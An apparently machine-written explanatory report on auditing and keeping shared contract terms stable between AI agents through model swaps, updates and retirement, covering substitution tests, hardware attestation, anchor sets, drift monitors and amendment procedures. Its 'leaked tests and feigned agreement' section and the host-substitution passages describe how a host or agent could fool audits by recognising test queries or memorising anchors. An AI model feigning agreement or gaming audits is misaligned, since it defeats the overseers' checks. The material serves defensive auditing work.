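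*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test whose queries look like normal traffic. The tester sends the host real users' prompts, each only once, and runs each prompt 100 times on a trusted local copy of the model. The tester then ranks all 101 responses by how probable their words are under the local copy and notes where the host's response falls. If the host runs the same model, its responses are equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If they cluster, for example among the least probable responses, the host is probably running something else.

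Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over shares of substituted responses from zero to 100%. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit quantised models, but only 5% to 13% for 8-bit ones, which are closer to the original. They did not try the test against a host that knows how the test works. Such a host could send prompts to the genuine model whenever it expected a substitute to give an unusual answer.

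Honest hosts run the same model with different temperatures, default instructions and repetition penalties, usually without documenting them, and a sensitive test can mistake these differences for a change of model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the rank-based test and model equality testing to allow for such differences. With 200 requests, neither test could then detect a host that used another model for 10% of its responses.

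Their own method first adjusts for anything that shifts all responses together, then counts the responses that the genuine model would be very unlikely to produce. It raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 honest services. In 13 of 16 settings, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. Each audit cost less than $0.16, not counting the two to eight minutes it ran on one graphics chip.

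The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When Qwen3.6-27B replaced Qwen3.8-27B in 10% of responses, the method detected the substitution 33% of the time with short responses and 69% with long ones. With long responses from the developer's own platform, it almost never detected it. This is a serious gap for an agreement, because a neighbouring version is a likely substitute and can still give different verdicts.

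The rank-based test and the method of Mei and colleagues both need the model's weights. Parties who hold the weights can also run the disputed cases themselves, which checks the verdicts more directly. The tests are more useful when a host handles thousands of small decisions and the parties want to sample its work.

### Hardware attestation

The tests so far infer a model's identity from its answers. With hardware attestation, the computer supplies evidence of which software and weights it is running. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, an area that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter what runs inside. Cai and colleagues and *Attestable Audit* (2026) describe versions of the process that work roughly like this:

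1. The host publishes the source code of its model server, and the parties check it.
2. When the server starts, the hardware measures the loaded software and signs the result with a key that the parties can trace to the manufacturer.
3. The server computes a hash of the model's weights and adds it to the signed evidence.
4. Each party checks the signature, compares the software with the published code, and compares the hash with the one in the agreement.

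The server also creates an encryption key inside the protected area, which stops the operator from secretly diverting a dispute to another machine. Recognising test queries no longer helps a dishonest host, because the evidence covers the server that answers the real disputes.

Attestation could also work for closed models, because the weights can stay private. With a closed model, the parties can use the hash to check that the model is the same one as at signing, but not that it is the one the developer advertised.

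Protection slows the model modestly. In tests by Cai and colleagues on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it cut the number of tokens per second by 15% when the server handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites an overhead of under 7% for a model of that size and almost none for one with 70 billion parameters.

Attestation requires the parties to trust the chip maker's keys and hardware instead of the host. They must also trust the server's code, because a hidden flaw could let the server report the right hash while using other weights. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that Nvidia's certificate confirms that the graphics chip is genuine and running in its protected mode, but this does not identify the model. The host must also agree to offer attestation, and attestation does not keep a snapshot available.

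### Terms for a missing or altered interpreter

If the snapshot is retired and every request returns an error, a program that counts errors as undecided will apply the sample manifest's default and classify all 400 disputed listings as harmless. The marketplace would lose 15,000 a month in penalties even though no one had judged a listing. The agreement should therefore treat a missing interpreter differently from an undecided case. It could hold disputed penalties until an agreed fallback takes over, and set a date by which the money must go to someone if no fallback has taken over.

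The agreement needs to define "missing", such as three days of failed requests or the loss of a setting that the manifest requires. The definition should also cover redirects. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1, but that advice is for software developers in general. If the agents follow it automatically, they replace their interpreter with one that neither owner chose.

"Altered" is harder to define because tests raise false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag an unchanged model two or three times a year. If the parties repeat each failed test with fresh queries and act only on a second failure, a false alarm should occur about once in eight years. They can act on a mismatched hash without repeating the check. The agreement should also state what a confirmed change triggers, such as a duty to renegotiate.

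If a check fails, the verdicts given since the last successful check are in doubt. Up to 15,000 in penalties may depend on the wrong model if checks are monthly, compared with about 500 if they are daily. The parties could delay each payment until the next check succeeds, so that nobody has to recover money already paid.

Someone also has to watch for retirement notices. OpenAI's API can list a model's shutdown date, which an agent could check every day. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own API, so the agreement should require whichever party gets the email to forward it within a few days. The agreement should also set a deadline for submitting disputes that leaves time to run the snapshot on them. Before the shutdown, the parties can also run the snapshot on a large collection of past listings and save its verdicts for use after the model is gone.

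## Can shared examples and test cases hold a term in place?

A snapshot's saved verdicts stay useful after the model is no longer available, because the parties can show the same listings to any later agent and compare its answers. The owners can also agree on the verdicts themselves, without a snapshot. Either way they get an anchor set, a file of cases and answers that doesn't depend on a developer or a host. But a few hundred cases must then represent the 20,000 listings the marketplace carries each month, including kinds of listing that nobody has seen yet.

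### How two agents certify a term

Schoenegger and colleagues set out a procedure for testing whether two agents read a term alike:

1. The parties collect *events*, which are cases that both agents can inspect. Each event has a permanent public identifier, so that anyone can look it up later.
2. Both agents apply the term to a sample of events and answer yes, no or undecided.
3. A public ledger records every verdict, and nobody can alter an entry without leaving a trace.
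4. A program counts the events that at least one agent decided (n), the events that both decided (k), and the events on which one agent answered yes and the other no (c).
5. The program calculates the *coverage*, k/n, and an upper bound on the true contradiction rate.
6. The term passes if the coverage reaches an agreed floor and the bound is no higher than an agreed limit.

The terms that pass make up the *certified core*. The agents may use only these terms when they have to reach the same decision, but they can use others when little is at stake. An arbitrator can redo the arithmetic from the ledger without trusting either party. The parties *recertify* each term at set intervals on a fresh sample of recent events, and remove any term that fails from the core.

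The procedure needs a coverage floor because an undecided verdict never counts as a contradiction. Suppose the marketplace agent decides all 1,000 listings, while the moderation agent decides the 100 easiest and answers "undecided" to the rest. The two agree on all 100, so coverage is 10%, which is the floor that Schoenegger and colleagues used in their simulations. The term "harmful" would then pass, even though the agents have no shared verdict on the other 900. Parties who pay penalties on a term need a much higher floor.

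### How many cases the test needs

If two agents contradict each other twice in 100 cases, their true rate could be 1% or 5%. To allow for luck, the protocol uses the Wilson bound:

u = [p̂ + z²/2k + z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

Here p̂ is the observed contradiction rate, c/k, and z depends on the confidence the parties want (1.645 for 95%). With 2 contradictions in 100, the numerator is 0.020 + 0.0135 + 0.0267 = 0.0602. Dividing by 1.027 gives a bound of about 5.9%, so the term fails a 5% limit. With 4 contradictions in 200, the observed rate is still 2%, but the bound falls to about 4.4% and the term passes.

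The next table shows how the rule works with a 5% limit. The last three columns give the chance that a term passes, depending on its true contradiction rate.

| Cases both agents decided | Contradictions allowed | True rate 1% | True rate 4% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0 | 59% | 12% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 1 | 74% | 9% | 3.7% |
| 200 | 4 | 95% | 10% | 2.6% |

In the marketplace, the contradiction rate was 1% at signing and 4% after the month-five update. The updated agent would usually fail a test on 100 or 200 listings, but only because a test that small allows very few contradictions. Its true rate is still below the limit, so it would be more likely to pass a larger test. With 2,000 comparisons, it would pass about two times in three.

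A 5% limit is too high for this agreement. It allows 1,000 contested listings a month, and if half of them carry a penalty, the parties could be disputing 25,000, two and a half times the monthly fee. They should base the limit on the sum they can afford to dispute. On the same assumption, a 2% limit caps contested penalties at about 10,000, the same as the fee.

### What a certificate guarantees

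According to the protocol's main theorem, a certified term's true contradiction rate is within the limit with at least the chosen confidence. The Wilson formula only approximates this guarantee. It certifies a term after 52 comparisons without a contradiction, but agents with a true rate of 5% will have no contradictions in 52 comparisons about 6.9% of the time (0.95⁵²), more often than the 5% the theorem allows. The exact Clopper-Pearson test requires 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

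*Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* (Liu and Kott, 2009) compares ten such formulas. For upper bounds on low rates, the Wilson formula is mostly conservative, but its actual confidence falls below the stated level at some rates. The exact test always meets the stated level, though its bounds are wider. When money depends on the result, that guarantee is worth running seven more test cases.

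The theorem's wording causes a bigger problem because the test limits only the chance that a bad term passes. The share of certified terms that are bad also depends on which terms the parties tested. Suppose they test 100 terms on 100 cases each, and every term has a true rate just above 5%. About four will pass by luck, and all of those certificates will be wrong. A party could also repeat a failed test until the term passes. A term with a true rate of 5% has a 53% chance of passing at least one of 20 tests with 100 fresh cases each, so the agreement should limit retests.

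The guarantee covers one term at a time, so if a penalty depends on three certified terms with a 5% limit each, the agents could reach different conclusions in up to 15% of cases. The guarantee also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the agents will face, so it doesn't apply to a hand-picked set.

### Results from simulations and language models

Schoenegger and colleagues first tried the protocol on simulated agents that applied six colour terms to 1,000 events. They used 400 events for certification and 600 to measure the results. To imitate a model's ordinary variation, they turned 5% of verdicts into "undecided" and reversed 1% of the rest. Both the limit and the allowed risk of error were 5%.

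| Simulated agents | Contradictions using all terms | Contradictions using certified terms | Terms certified, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same readings | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Different readings of some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Random readings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The protocol kept contradictions at about 2% in every condition, mainly by certifying fewer terms as the agents' readings diverged. Even agents with identical readings lost more than a third of their vocabulary, because their random errors alone produced a contradiction rate of about 2%. A limited sample is often too small to show that such a rate is below 5%.

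In another simulation, the researchers made the agents' readings diverge partway through. Without recertification, contradictions on core terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. With recertification, the protocol removed the affected term and the rate returned to about 2%, but the core shrank from an average of 4.4 terms to 3.5. In the marketplace, the protocol could remove "harmful", and the penalty clause would then not apply to anything until the parties agreed on a new reading.

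The test with real language models was much smaller. It used the two fine-tuned copies of a small model described earlier. Certification used 120 moderation scenarios and a 6% limit. The copies never contradicted each other on "benign" and did so in 2% of cases on "sensitive". The choice of limit matters, since 2 contradictions in 100 would pass at 6% but fail at 5%. On 50 held-out events, the contradiction rate was 5.3% with all six terms and 2.6% with the two certified ones.

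That improvement rests on very few cases. Two terms and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% means one or two contradictions. If there were 2 in 77, the protocol's formula would put the upper bound at 7.5%, above the rate for all six terms. The experiment shows that the procedure runs on language models, but it is too small to measure how much the procedure helps.

Recertification also misses an update that shifts both agents' readings together. To catch such an update, the parties can rerun the events from signing, which are still in the ledger, and compare each agent's new readings with its own earlier record.

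### Checking a new version against fixed cases

Zhang and Yang built their 200-call audit around a fixed set of this kind. It has 48 anchors, made up of 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary research proposals. The old and new versions score all 48, and the parties then ask three questions in order.

| Question | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new version still tell cases apart? | More than half its scores are identical, or it separates sound from flawed anchors by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Do not use it |
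| Has the order of the cases changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than two runs of either version do | Score the cases again or keep the old version |
| Has the scale moved? | More than 10% of accept-or-reject verdicts differ | Use the anchors to convert between the scales |

Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing some of their data, so they then fixed the thresholds and tried the audit on the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. In the audit, the new version appeared stricter but still worked well, and a larger test on 220 other proposals confirmed this. Converting the scores with the anchors cut the share of differing verdicts on those proposals from 33% to 19%.

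The anchors were a poor guide to the size of a shift. They overstated the move towards strictness in the update from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, at 0.30 standard deviations against 0.11 on the wider pool, and understated the shift in the GPT update, at 0.45 against 0.73. Only 12.5% of anchor verdicts changed, compared with 33% on the pool. Parties who want to know how many penalties an update will alter should therefore measure this on a random sample of real listings.

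Anchors also need to span the whole scale. The old Gemma version had scored all its anchors between 6 and 8, so they didn't show how to convert a score of 3, and a conversion rule fitted to half of them widened the gap between versions. About 24 anchors were enough to diagnose a judge that still worked, provided the set deliberately included both sound and flawed cases. Of the random draws of eight anchors, 62% couldn't be used for the check that compares the two groups.

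An audit before an announced update can't catch silent changes, but the parties can look for those by slipping anchors into the agent's normal work. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items in which a different judge took over after item 300. Because the anchors and their human labels stay the same, a lasting change in the gap between those labels and the judge's scores can't come from the items and points to the judge. When a real newer model took over, with Gemini 3.5 Flash replacing 3.1 Pro, average scores moved by no more than 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1.

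With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, Li's method caught this change in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and a check every five items, it caught the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 items, or 100 checks. Parties that only occasionally check a small anchor set will probably miss a subtle change.

Checking more often creates false alarms if the parties use an ordinary statistical test, because every repeat is another chance to be wrong. When Li repeated a standard test at the 5% level after each check, it raised an alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams of answers and 67% of those of summaries. Li's alternative works like a running bet. The monitor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets at each check that the judge has become harsher, multiplying its money by

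1 + λ(q − g)

Here g is the current gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, q is the average gap at the start, and λ is the stake. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets gain nothing on average, and the money has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the monitoring continues. Suppose q is 0.5 and a harsher judge lowers g to 0.45. At a stake of 1, the money grows by 5% per check and passes 20 after 62 checks. A matching bet tests whether the judge has become more lenient.

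### Many rules fit the same examples

Agreement on a set of examples doesn't determine how an agent will judge the next case. If 20,000 new listings arrive and each gets a yes or a no, there are 2^20,000 possible patterns of verdicts, all consistent with the same 200 anchors.

Philosophers have made this point about human language. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined later. Saul Kripke drew a similar puzzle from Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* explains it with arithmetic. Suppose someone has only added numbers below 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person has always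 meant "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition for numbers below 57 and the answer 5 otherwise. All the person's past sums fit both rules, so they can't show that 68 + 57 should be 125.

The statistical test still holds despite these objections. If the test cases are a random sample of the month's listings, the test bounds how often the agents' verdicts differ on listings like those, whatever rules the agents follow. Similarly, a person who never adds numbers above 56 gets the same answers whether "plus" means addition or quaddition. Two language models trained on similar text are also unlikely to differ in ways as strange as "grue".

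But an update can produce a more ordinary version of the same problem. Suppose one reading of "harmful" is based on dangerous goods and another also covers manipulative selling. The two will agree on every anchor if none of the anchors is manipulative. They will disagree about the lamp with the fake countdown clock, or about listings in which sellers start to hide instructions to shopping agents. Passing the test doesn't show that the readings agree on kinds of listing that were absent from the sample. Rare kinds are easy to miss, since one that makes up one listing in 1,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing among 200 random cases.

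W. V. O. Quine's example raises a different difficulty, because the possible meanings of a word give the same verdict in every case. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. A passage quoted in *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* explains that the word could refer to rabbits, to brief stages of rabbits or to attached parts of rabbits, and that the speaker would assent to it in exactly the same situations whichever it meant.

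Two agents can agree on every yes-or-no test case and still count violations differently. Suppose an agreement sets a penalty of 50 per harmful listing, and one page offers ten banned knives. Both agents agree that the page is harmful, but one counts the page as a single listing and the other counts each knife as a separate listing, so the penalty is either 50 or 500. The anchor set should therefore include some cases that state the agreed number of violations and the resulting payment.

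### Choosing cases that expose differences

Clear cases, such as a listing for a live grenade, show little about how an agent reads a term, because almost any reading gets them right. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports a related effect in rankings of language models. Popular benchmarks compare every model with a single reference model, or anchor. The paper tested 22 anchors and found that the best and worst models made poor ones. They beat or lost to nearly every other model, so the results showed little about how the others compared.

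To find informative cases before signing, each side can write listings that it expects the other's agent to misread. The marketplace's staff might try a replica pistol, a kitchen knife that the seller recommends for self-defence, or a lamp whose discount has a real deadline. The owners can then resolve any disagreement in the draft, before anyone owes a penalty.

Borderline cases also make the test more sensitive. Suppose a quick screen marks 2,000 of the month's 20,000 listings as doubtful, and these include nearly all the contested ones. At signing, 200 of the 2,000 are contested, and after the month-five update 800 are. A sample of 100 doubtful listings would contain about 10 contested ones before the update and 40 after it, a rise too large to attribute to chance. A sample of 100 from all listings would show a rise from only about 1 to 4.

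However, the screen can select only cases that somebody already finds doubtful. A screen for weapons and drugs would miss an ordinary lamp, which is the listing where the new concept makes a difference. Hand-picked cases also can't support the protocol's guarantee, which needs a random sample. The parties therefore need both hand-picked and random cases, and they should keep the two results separate.

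### Phrases, contexts and ageing cases

Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that two agents may pass the tests for "high" and "risk" and still disagree about "high-risk". The simplest remedy is to test each phrase exactly as it appears in the agreement. If a clause penalises "repeated listing of dangerous goods", the test cases should be seller histories, because the agents have to agree on what counts as "repeated" as well as "dangerous".

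A word can also mean different things in different settings, as "sensitive" does in medicine and politics. If one agent makes this distinction and the other doesn't, the term will correctly fail the test, but only if the sample includes both settings. A marketplace that plans to sell medicines therefore needs medical listings in the test before it starts selling them. Observable terms such as "parcel delivered" should pass more easily, for the reasons the theory of natural latents gives.

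Anchor sets go out of date as sellers change what they sell and owners change their minds about what they want removed. Li notes that an anchor test treats the human labels as correct. If the human standard changes, the test will still report a gap, but the gap no longer shows that the judge has changed. The labels then need to be updated.

If the parties replaced the whole set at once, the new version would have no cases in common with the old one. They could instead replace 50 of 200 cases each quarter, so that successive versions always share 150. The current agents should not label the new cases, because each update's interpretation of the term would then become part of the standard for judging the next update, and the term's meaning could shift a long way without any update failing a test. The owners' staff can label the new cases, or a pinned snapshot can do it for as long as it remains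 available.

### Leaked tests and feigned agreement

An agent can pass a test because its model has already seen the answers. Zhang and Yang checked for this by asking models to identify the papers behind the proposals. Qwen 3.6 named 29% of them and Qwen 3.5 named 12%. On the recognised proposals, the gap between the versions was wider by 0.155 standard deviations. These proposals were also older and better than the rest, so recognition may not explain the wider gap. A model can also sometimes work out a title it has never seen. Still, a newer version may recognise more of a fixed test than its predecessor did.

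A public ledger makes leaks more likely, because developers can train on the same entries that an arbitrator uses to check a certificate. The parties can reduce this risk by keeping some cases hidden until after the test. Before each test, they put the hidden cases and the agreed verdicts in a file and publish only its hash. Afterwards, they publish the file so that anyone can check it against the hash, and they add the cases to the public set. Each owner should supply half of the hidden cases, so that neither can fill the test with traps.

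Comparing an agent's results on the public and hidden anchors shows whether it has memorised the public ones. Suppose the two sets are equally difficult, and the agent contradicts none of 200 public anchors but 8 of 100 hidden ones. If it were equally likely to err on any anchor, all eight errors would fall in the hidden set about once in 8,000 tests.

Feigned agreement is harder to catch. An agent could recognise the test, give the expected answers and then return to its own reading. Schoenegger and colleagues described the planning this requires as "likely beyond current architectures", but an agreement shouldn't rest on that judgement. An agent's owner, like a dishonest host, could get the same result without any planning by the agent if they sent anything that looks like a test to an older version of the model. The researchers suggest random timing and hidden test cases if agents become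 able to plan such deception.

The best protection may be to test the moderation agent on its ordinary work. It already judges every live listing, and its removals are on record. The marketplace's agent can judge a random sample of the same listings, so that the contradiction rate is based on decisions that had real consequences. To fake agreement, the moderation agent would have to remove the listings, which the agreement requires anyway.

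### Recording reasons beside verdicts

Two agents can give the same verdict for different reasons and then disagree on a later case. Suppose both remove a lamp, one because its plug is unsafe and the other because of its fake countdown clock. A record of their verdicts shows full agreement, but they may disagree about the next lamp if it has a safe plug and the same fake clock.

*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) points out the same gap in systems where several agents vote and certify the result. The record looks the same even when the agents reached their shared verdict for incompatible reasons. The researchers tested whether software could detect agents that gave the right verdict with corrupted reasoning. A small language model that compared the meaning of the explanations caught 0% to 8% of the corrupted ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the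 honest ones. A simple comparison of wording caught 38% to 80% of the corrupted ones.

Comparing the meanings of agents' explanations didn't expose the corrupted ones, because honest agents explained the same verdict in very different ways. When Xu and colleagues required a stricter answer format, the variation among honest explanations shrank about twentyfold, and the corrupted ones became easier to distinguish.

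The marketplace could therefore have both agents fill in a short form for each anchor, giving the category of harm from a fixed list, the part of the listing that shows it, and the clause that applies. If a new version of an agent gives the same verdicts under different categories, it has probably changed how it interprets the term, even if no penalty has changed yet. The forms can't replace the verdicts, since Mistral Small 3.2 wrote sensible comments even though its scores had lost nearly all resolution.

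### The cost for the marketplace

Most of the cost is human labour. Suppose each owner assigns one reviewer at 30 an hour, and each reviewer spends two minutes per case. Suppose also that the two disagree on one case in ten and spend ten minutes discussing each disagreement. Agreeing on 200 anchors then costs 600, and each quarterly replacement of 50 anchors costs 150.

Model calls are far cheaper. Li paid $0.00156 for a call to a strong judge that read about 600 tokens and wrote 30. For a 2% limit, the parties could have both agents judge 1,500 random listings and allow 20 contradictions, the most the exact test permits. A pair of agents with a true contradiction rate of 1% would pass about 92% of the time. The table is based on running this check at signing and after each of four updates, and running the anchors five times after each update. It excludes the cost of processing photos.

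| Item | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| Agreeing on 200 anchors | 600 |
| Replacing 50 anchors three times | 450 |
| Five tests on 1,500 random listings | 23 |
| Four reruns of the anchor set | 6 |
| Total | 1,079 |

The total is 0.9% of the 120,000 the marketplace pays in fees each year. One check before the month-five update would cost about 6 in model calls. It would find around 60 contradictions in the random sample, three times the number allowed, before the update could add 15,000 a month to disputed penalties.

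The cost depends on the number of evaluative terms and hardly at all on the agreement's value. Ten terms as difficult as "harmful" would need ten anchor sets, costing nearly 11,000 in the first year. For an agreement worth 500 a month, even one set would cost 18% of its annual value. Small traders could share a public anchor set and divide the labelling cost among hundreds of agreements, but then every developer would know the test cases.

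## When should an update reopen the agreement, and how should it be amended?

Suppose a test before the month-five update finds 60 contradictions, and the agreement allows 20. The owners know that the updated agent reads "harmful" differently, but they still have to decide whether to keep the old reading, adopt the new one or write a third. Re-ratification gives both owners a say in that choice. It also takes staff time, so the agreement should specify which events require it.

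### Choosing a trigger

A trigger can fire when no reading has changed, or fail to fire when one has. A party can also use it to reopen a bargain it regrets.

| Trigger | False alarms | Misses | How a party could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of any new version | Many, because some updates barely change verdicts | Changes that nobody announces | Install a trivial update to reopen the terms |
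| Detected change in outputs | Many, if the parties ignore variation between runs | Changes confined to rare kinds of listing | Send test queries to the old version |
| Failed anchor test | Few, if the limit allows for that variation | Kinds of listing absent from the set | Train the agent on the anchors |
| Rise in disputes | Some, when sellers or products change | Two readings that shift together | File extra disputes, or hold them back |

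Variation between runs can be as large as the effect of a real change. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of seven models in three coding harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). On a set of hard tasks, changing the harness typically switched 13% of results between pass and fail, and so did rerunning the same set-up. A trigger set at 10% would therefore go off after a typical rerun, so the parties need to rerun the unchanged agent as a control.

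A rise in disputes is a late sign of a change. By the time contested listings have grown from 200 to 800 in a month, the parties are already disputing an extra 15,000 in penalties. But because disputes come from real listings, they can reveal a change that every test missed.

The parties can combine the triggers, starting with the one that takes the least effort. After notice of a new version, its owner would have to run the anchor test before switching. If disputes increased, both sides would have to run the test again. The owners would have to negotiate only if a test failed.

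### How many reviews a year

If each party updates its agent every two months and every update triggers a review, two parties hold 12 reviews a year and ten parties hold 60. If all ten share one agreement, each review also involves ten owners instead of two. Suppose a review takes each owner six hours of staff time at 30 an hour. Two parties then spend 4,320 a year together, and ten spend 108,000, nearly as much as the marketplace's yearly fee of 120,000.

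Testing each update first reduces the number of reviews, because only updates that fail need one. A test costs about 6 in model calls. If a third of updates fail, two parties hold four reviews a year at a cost of 1,440, and ten parties hold 20 at a cost of 36,000.

The parties could also save their updates for a shared window every two months. They would then hold six reviews a year regardless of the number of parties, and ten parties would spend 10,800, but useful updates would be delayed. Because urgent security fixes can't wait, the agreement should let them go ahead and keep the old reading binding until the next window.

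Ten companies may instead have separate agreements that depend on each other, as when a late delivery holds up a factory. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, by Zhongjie Wang and colleagues, tested a program that follows recorded dependencies to find what needs rechecking after a change. Across 500 simulated changes, the program flagged everything that was affected, but only 39% of what it flagged was affected. It saved 28% of the work of rechecking everything.

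### Reopening only when required behaviour changes

An update matters to the other party only if it changes something the agreement requires. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes writing the required behaviour in a *behaviour contract*, separate from the model and the prompt. The contract lists what the agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must withhold a decision or pass the case to a person. Each rule has a permanent number. Tests and settings refer to these numbers, but the contract never refers to the tests or settings, so a developer can replace the model without editing the contract. Any outside change, such as a model's retirement, becomes a reason to retest the agent against the same rules.

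Song tests each rule separately, because a release can raise overall accuracy from 86% to 91% and still cause a 4% regression on a compliance rule, such as the ban on leaking personal data. For safety rules, Song requires the agent to pass all of several repeated runs.

Liu and colleagues add a method for labelling each requirement *preserve*, *transform*, *add* or *retire* after a change of model, tools or users. They issue a new version of the contract only if the requirements themselves have changed. The table applies their labels to the marketplace.

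| Label | Example | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Recalled goods still come down within 24 hours | None |
| Transform | Hunting knives move from "weapons" to "sports equipment" but stay banned | Approval of the conversion |
| Add | Listings with hidden instructions to shopping agents must come down | Both owners |
| Retire | Replica pistols no longer have to come down | Both owners |

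A test that nobody ran, or whose result is unknown, does not count as a pass. Neither proposal has evidence from a controlled experiment that it makes agents more reliable.

This kind of contract also protects only what its terms cover. The month-five update would reopen the agreement because hunting knives that used to be removed now stay up, but the removal of lamps with fake countdown clocks would not, because the agreement has no rule against removing too much. A marketplace that wants protection against both changes also needs a prohibition, such as "must not remove listings outside the agreed categories".

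Parties can agree to some changes in advance. Wang and colleagues give the example of a clause that allows a two-day extension if a road closes. A party that uses the clause records the closure, and the text of the agreement does not change. The marketplace could similarly provide for disputed listings to be decided using the pinned snapshot for 30 days after a failed test. The owners would not need to consent again, because they accepted the arrangement at signing.

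### How an amendment takes effect

When the existing terms don't cover a change, the parties need new ones. The procedure that Wang and colleagues propose has six steps:

1. A party reports the change and the evidence for it.
2. A program uses the ledger of current obligations to work out who is affected and whose consent is needed.
3. The agents negotiate a candidate text.
4. The program checks that the candidate is valid and deals with every outstanding obligation.
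5. Each company whose consent is needed confirms that exact candidate through its own approval system.
6. The new version and its treatment of old obligations take effect together, in one step.

A hash ties consent to the text. If the marketplace approves a penalty of 40 and the other side then changes it to 45, the hash no longer matches and the approval lapses. Each confirmation also names the company, the role in which it consents and the period for which the confirmation is valid. Neither silence nor a chat message in which an agent writes "accept" counts as consent.

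The old version stays in force until the new one takes effect. Without this rule, the moderation agent might start applying a new definition while the marketplace's agent still claimed penalties under the old one.

An amendment can easily overlook a duty whose condition has not yet occurred. In the paper's main example, a road closure forces a buyer, a supplier and a carrier to reschedule a delivery. The buyer has promised to pay after accepting the goods, but has not accepted them yet. If the new schedule leaves out that payment, the supplier could deliver and be owed nothing. The program therefore draws up the list of obligations from the ledger, and a proposer cannot shorten it. Each obligation gets one of five entries.

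| Entry | Meaning | Marketplace example |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | The duty continues unchanged | The month-five fee, which is not yet due |
| Discharge | The party has performed it | Removals finished but not yet signed off |
| Excuse | An agreed exception applies | Listings missed during an exempt power cut |
| Breach | The party failed to perform it | 100 missed listings that both sides accept were harmful |
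| Waive | The party that is owed gives it up | Disputed penalties the marketplace drops in return for a clearer definition |

"Carry" applies only if the substance of the duty stays the same. If the parties cut the penalty for a duty from 50 to 40, they must close the old duty with one of the other entries and create a new one. This makes amendments longer, but it settles which reading applies to a listing that was already in dispute when the definition changed.

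### Results from simulated amendments

Wang and colleagues tested their safeguards with a Qwen 3.6 model playing companies in a simulated supply chain. For each safeguard, they ran 100 cases twice, once with the full system and once with that safeguard removed. Half the cases were ordinary, and half contained a trap, such as an amendment that left out an existing obligation. They counted an outcome as correct if the final record matched the expected one, including the treatment of every obligation.

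The rule that the list of obligations must come from the ledger made the clearest difference. On the 50 trap cases, outcomes were correct in 37 (74%) with the rule and 16 (32%) without it. Twenty-four cases were correct only with the rule, and three only without it. In 17 of those 24, the agents without the rule had already gone wrong by repeating themselves or stopping early, so blocking a bad amendment at the last moment was not the main reason for the difference. On ordinary cases, both versions were correct in 30 of 50, so the rule did not reduce accuracy there, but the agents still failed 40% of the time without a trap.

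Other results were less favourable. Agents got one of 50 trap cases right when they kept untriggered duties on the list, the safeguard meant to protect the supplier's payment, and ten right without it. The logs don't show whether the safeguard blocked legitimate progress or the agents without it took unsafe shortcuts. Agents scored zero on the trap cases both with and without the rule that everything takes effect in one step. Requiring every affected party to sign before the agreement closes made no reliable difference.

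The agents were also bad at writing amendments. In an earlier experiment, they tried to renegotiate in all 60 cases and submitted 62 proposals, but the system accepted only one. Forty-five proposals used an entry that wasn't one of the five allowed, such as "postponement", and 16 had the wrong format. The interface had given the agents little guidance.

A further comparison tested the collaboration-contract software and a system assembled from separate modules on 477 cases. The collaboration-contract software reached correct results in 11.1% of cases and the modular system in 11.3%, and neither completed an amendment. In more than 90% of cases, the agents never attempted the action the case was designed to test. Wang and colleagues do report one complete run, in which three agents signed an agreement, amended it after a road closure, delivered the goods and closed the agreement. They had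 developed the system on that same case and stopped once a run succeeded, so the run shows that the procedure can work but not how often it does.

The paper acknowledges that the model's ability and the action format may explain much of the failure, and it tested only Qwen models. For now, the ledger check seems worth adopting on its own, because it needs no negotiating skill and a simple program can refuse any amendment that omits an obligation.

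### Is the updated agent still the bound party?

The law holds the people and companies behind an agent responsible, so replacing its model doesn't release them. Wang and colleagues follow the same principle. A company that swaps one agent for another with the same authority changes how it performs the agreement but is still the party to it. Passing the duty to a different company requires an amendment.

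It is less clear what the new agent inherits from the old one. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent's identity consists of stored records, memory and code, and that the model is a replaceable part. It also asks whether, if someone copies the same memory into two running programs, both are the original. For an agreement, the danger is that one copy accepts an amendment that the other has refused. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) includes an agent's lasting commitments in its identity, along with rules about who may update it. The paper tests whether different models stay faithful to such a description, but doesn't follow one agent through a change of model.

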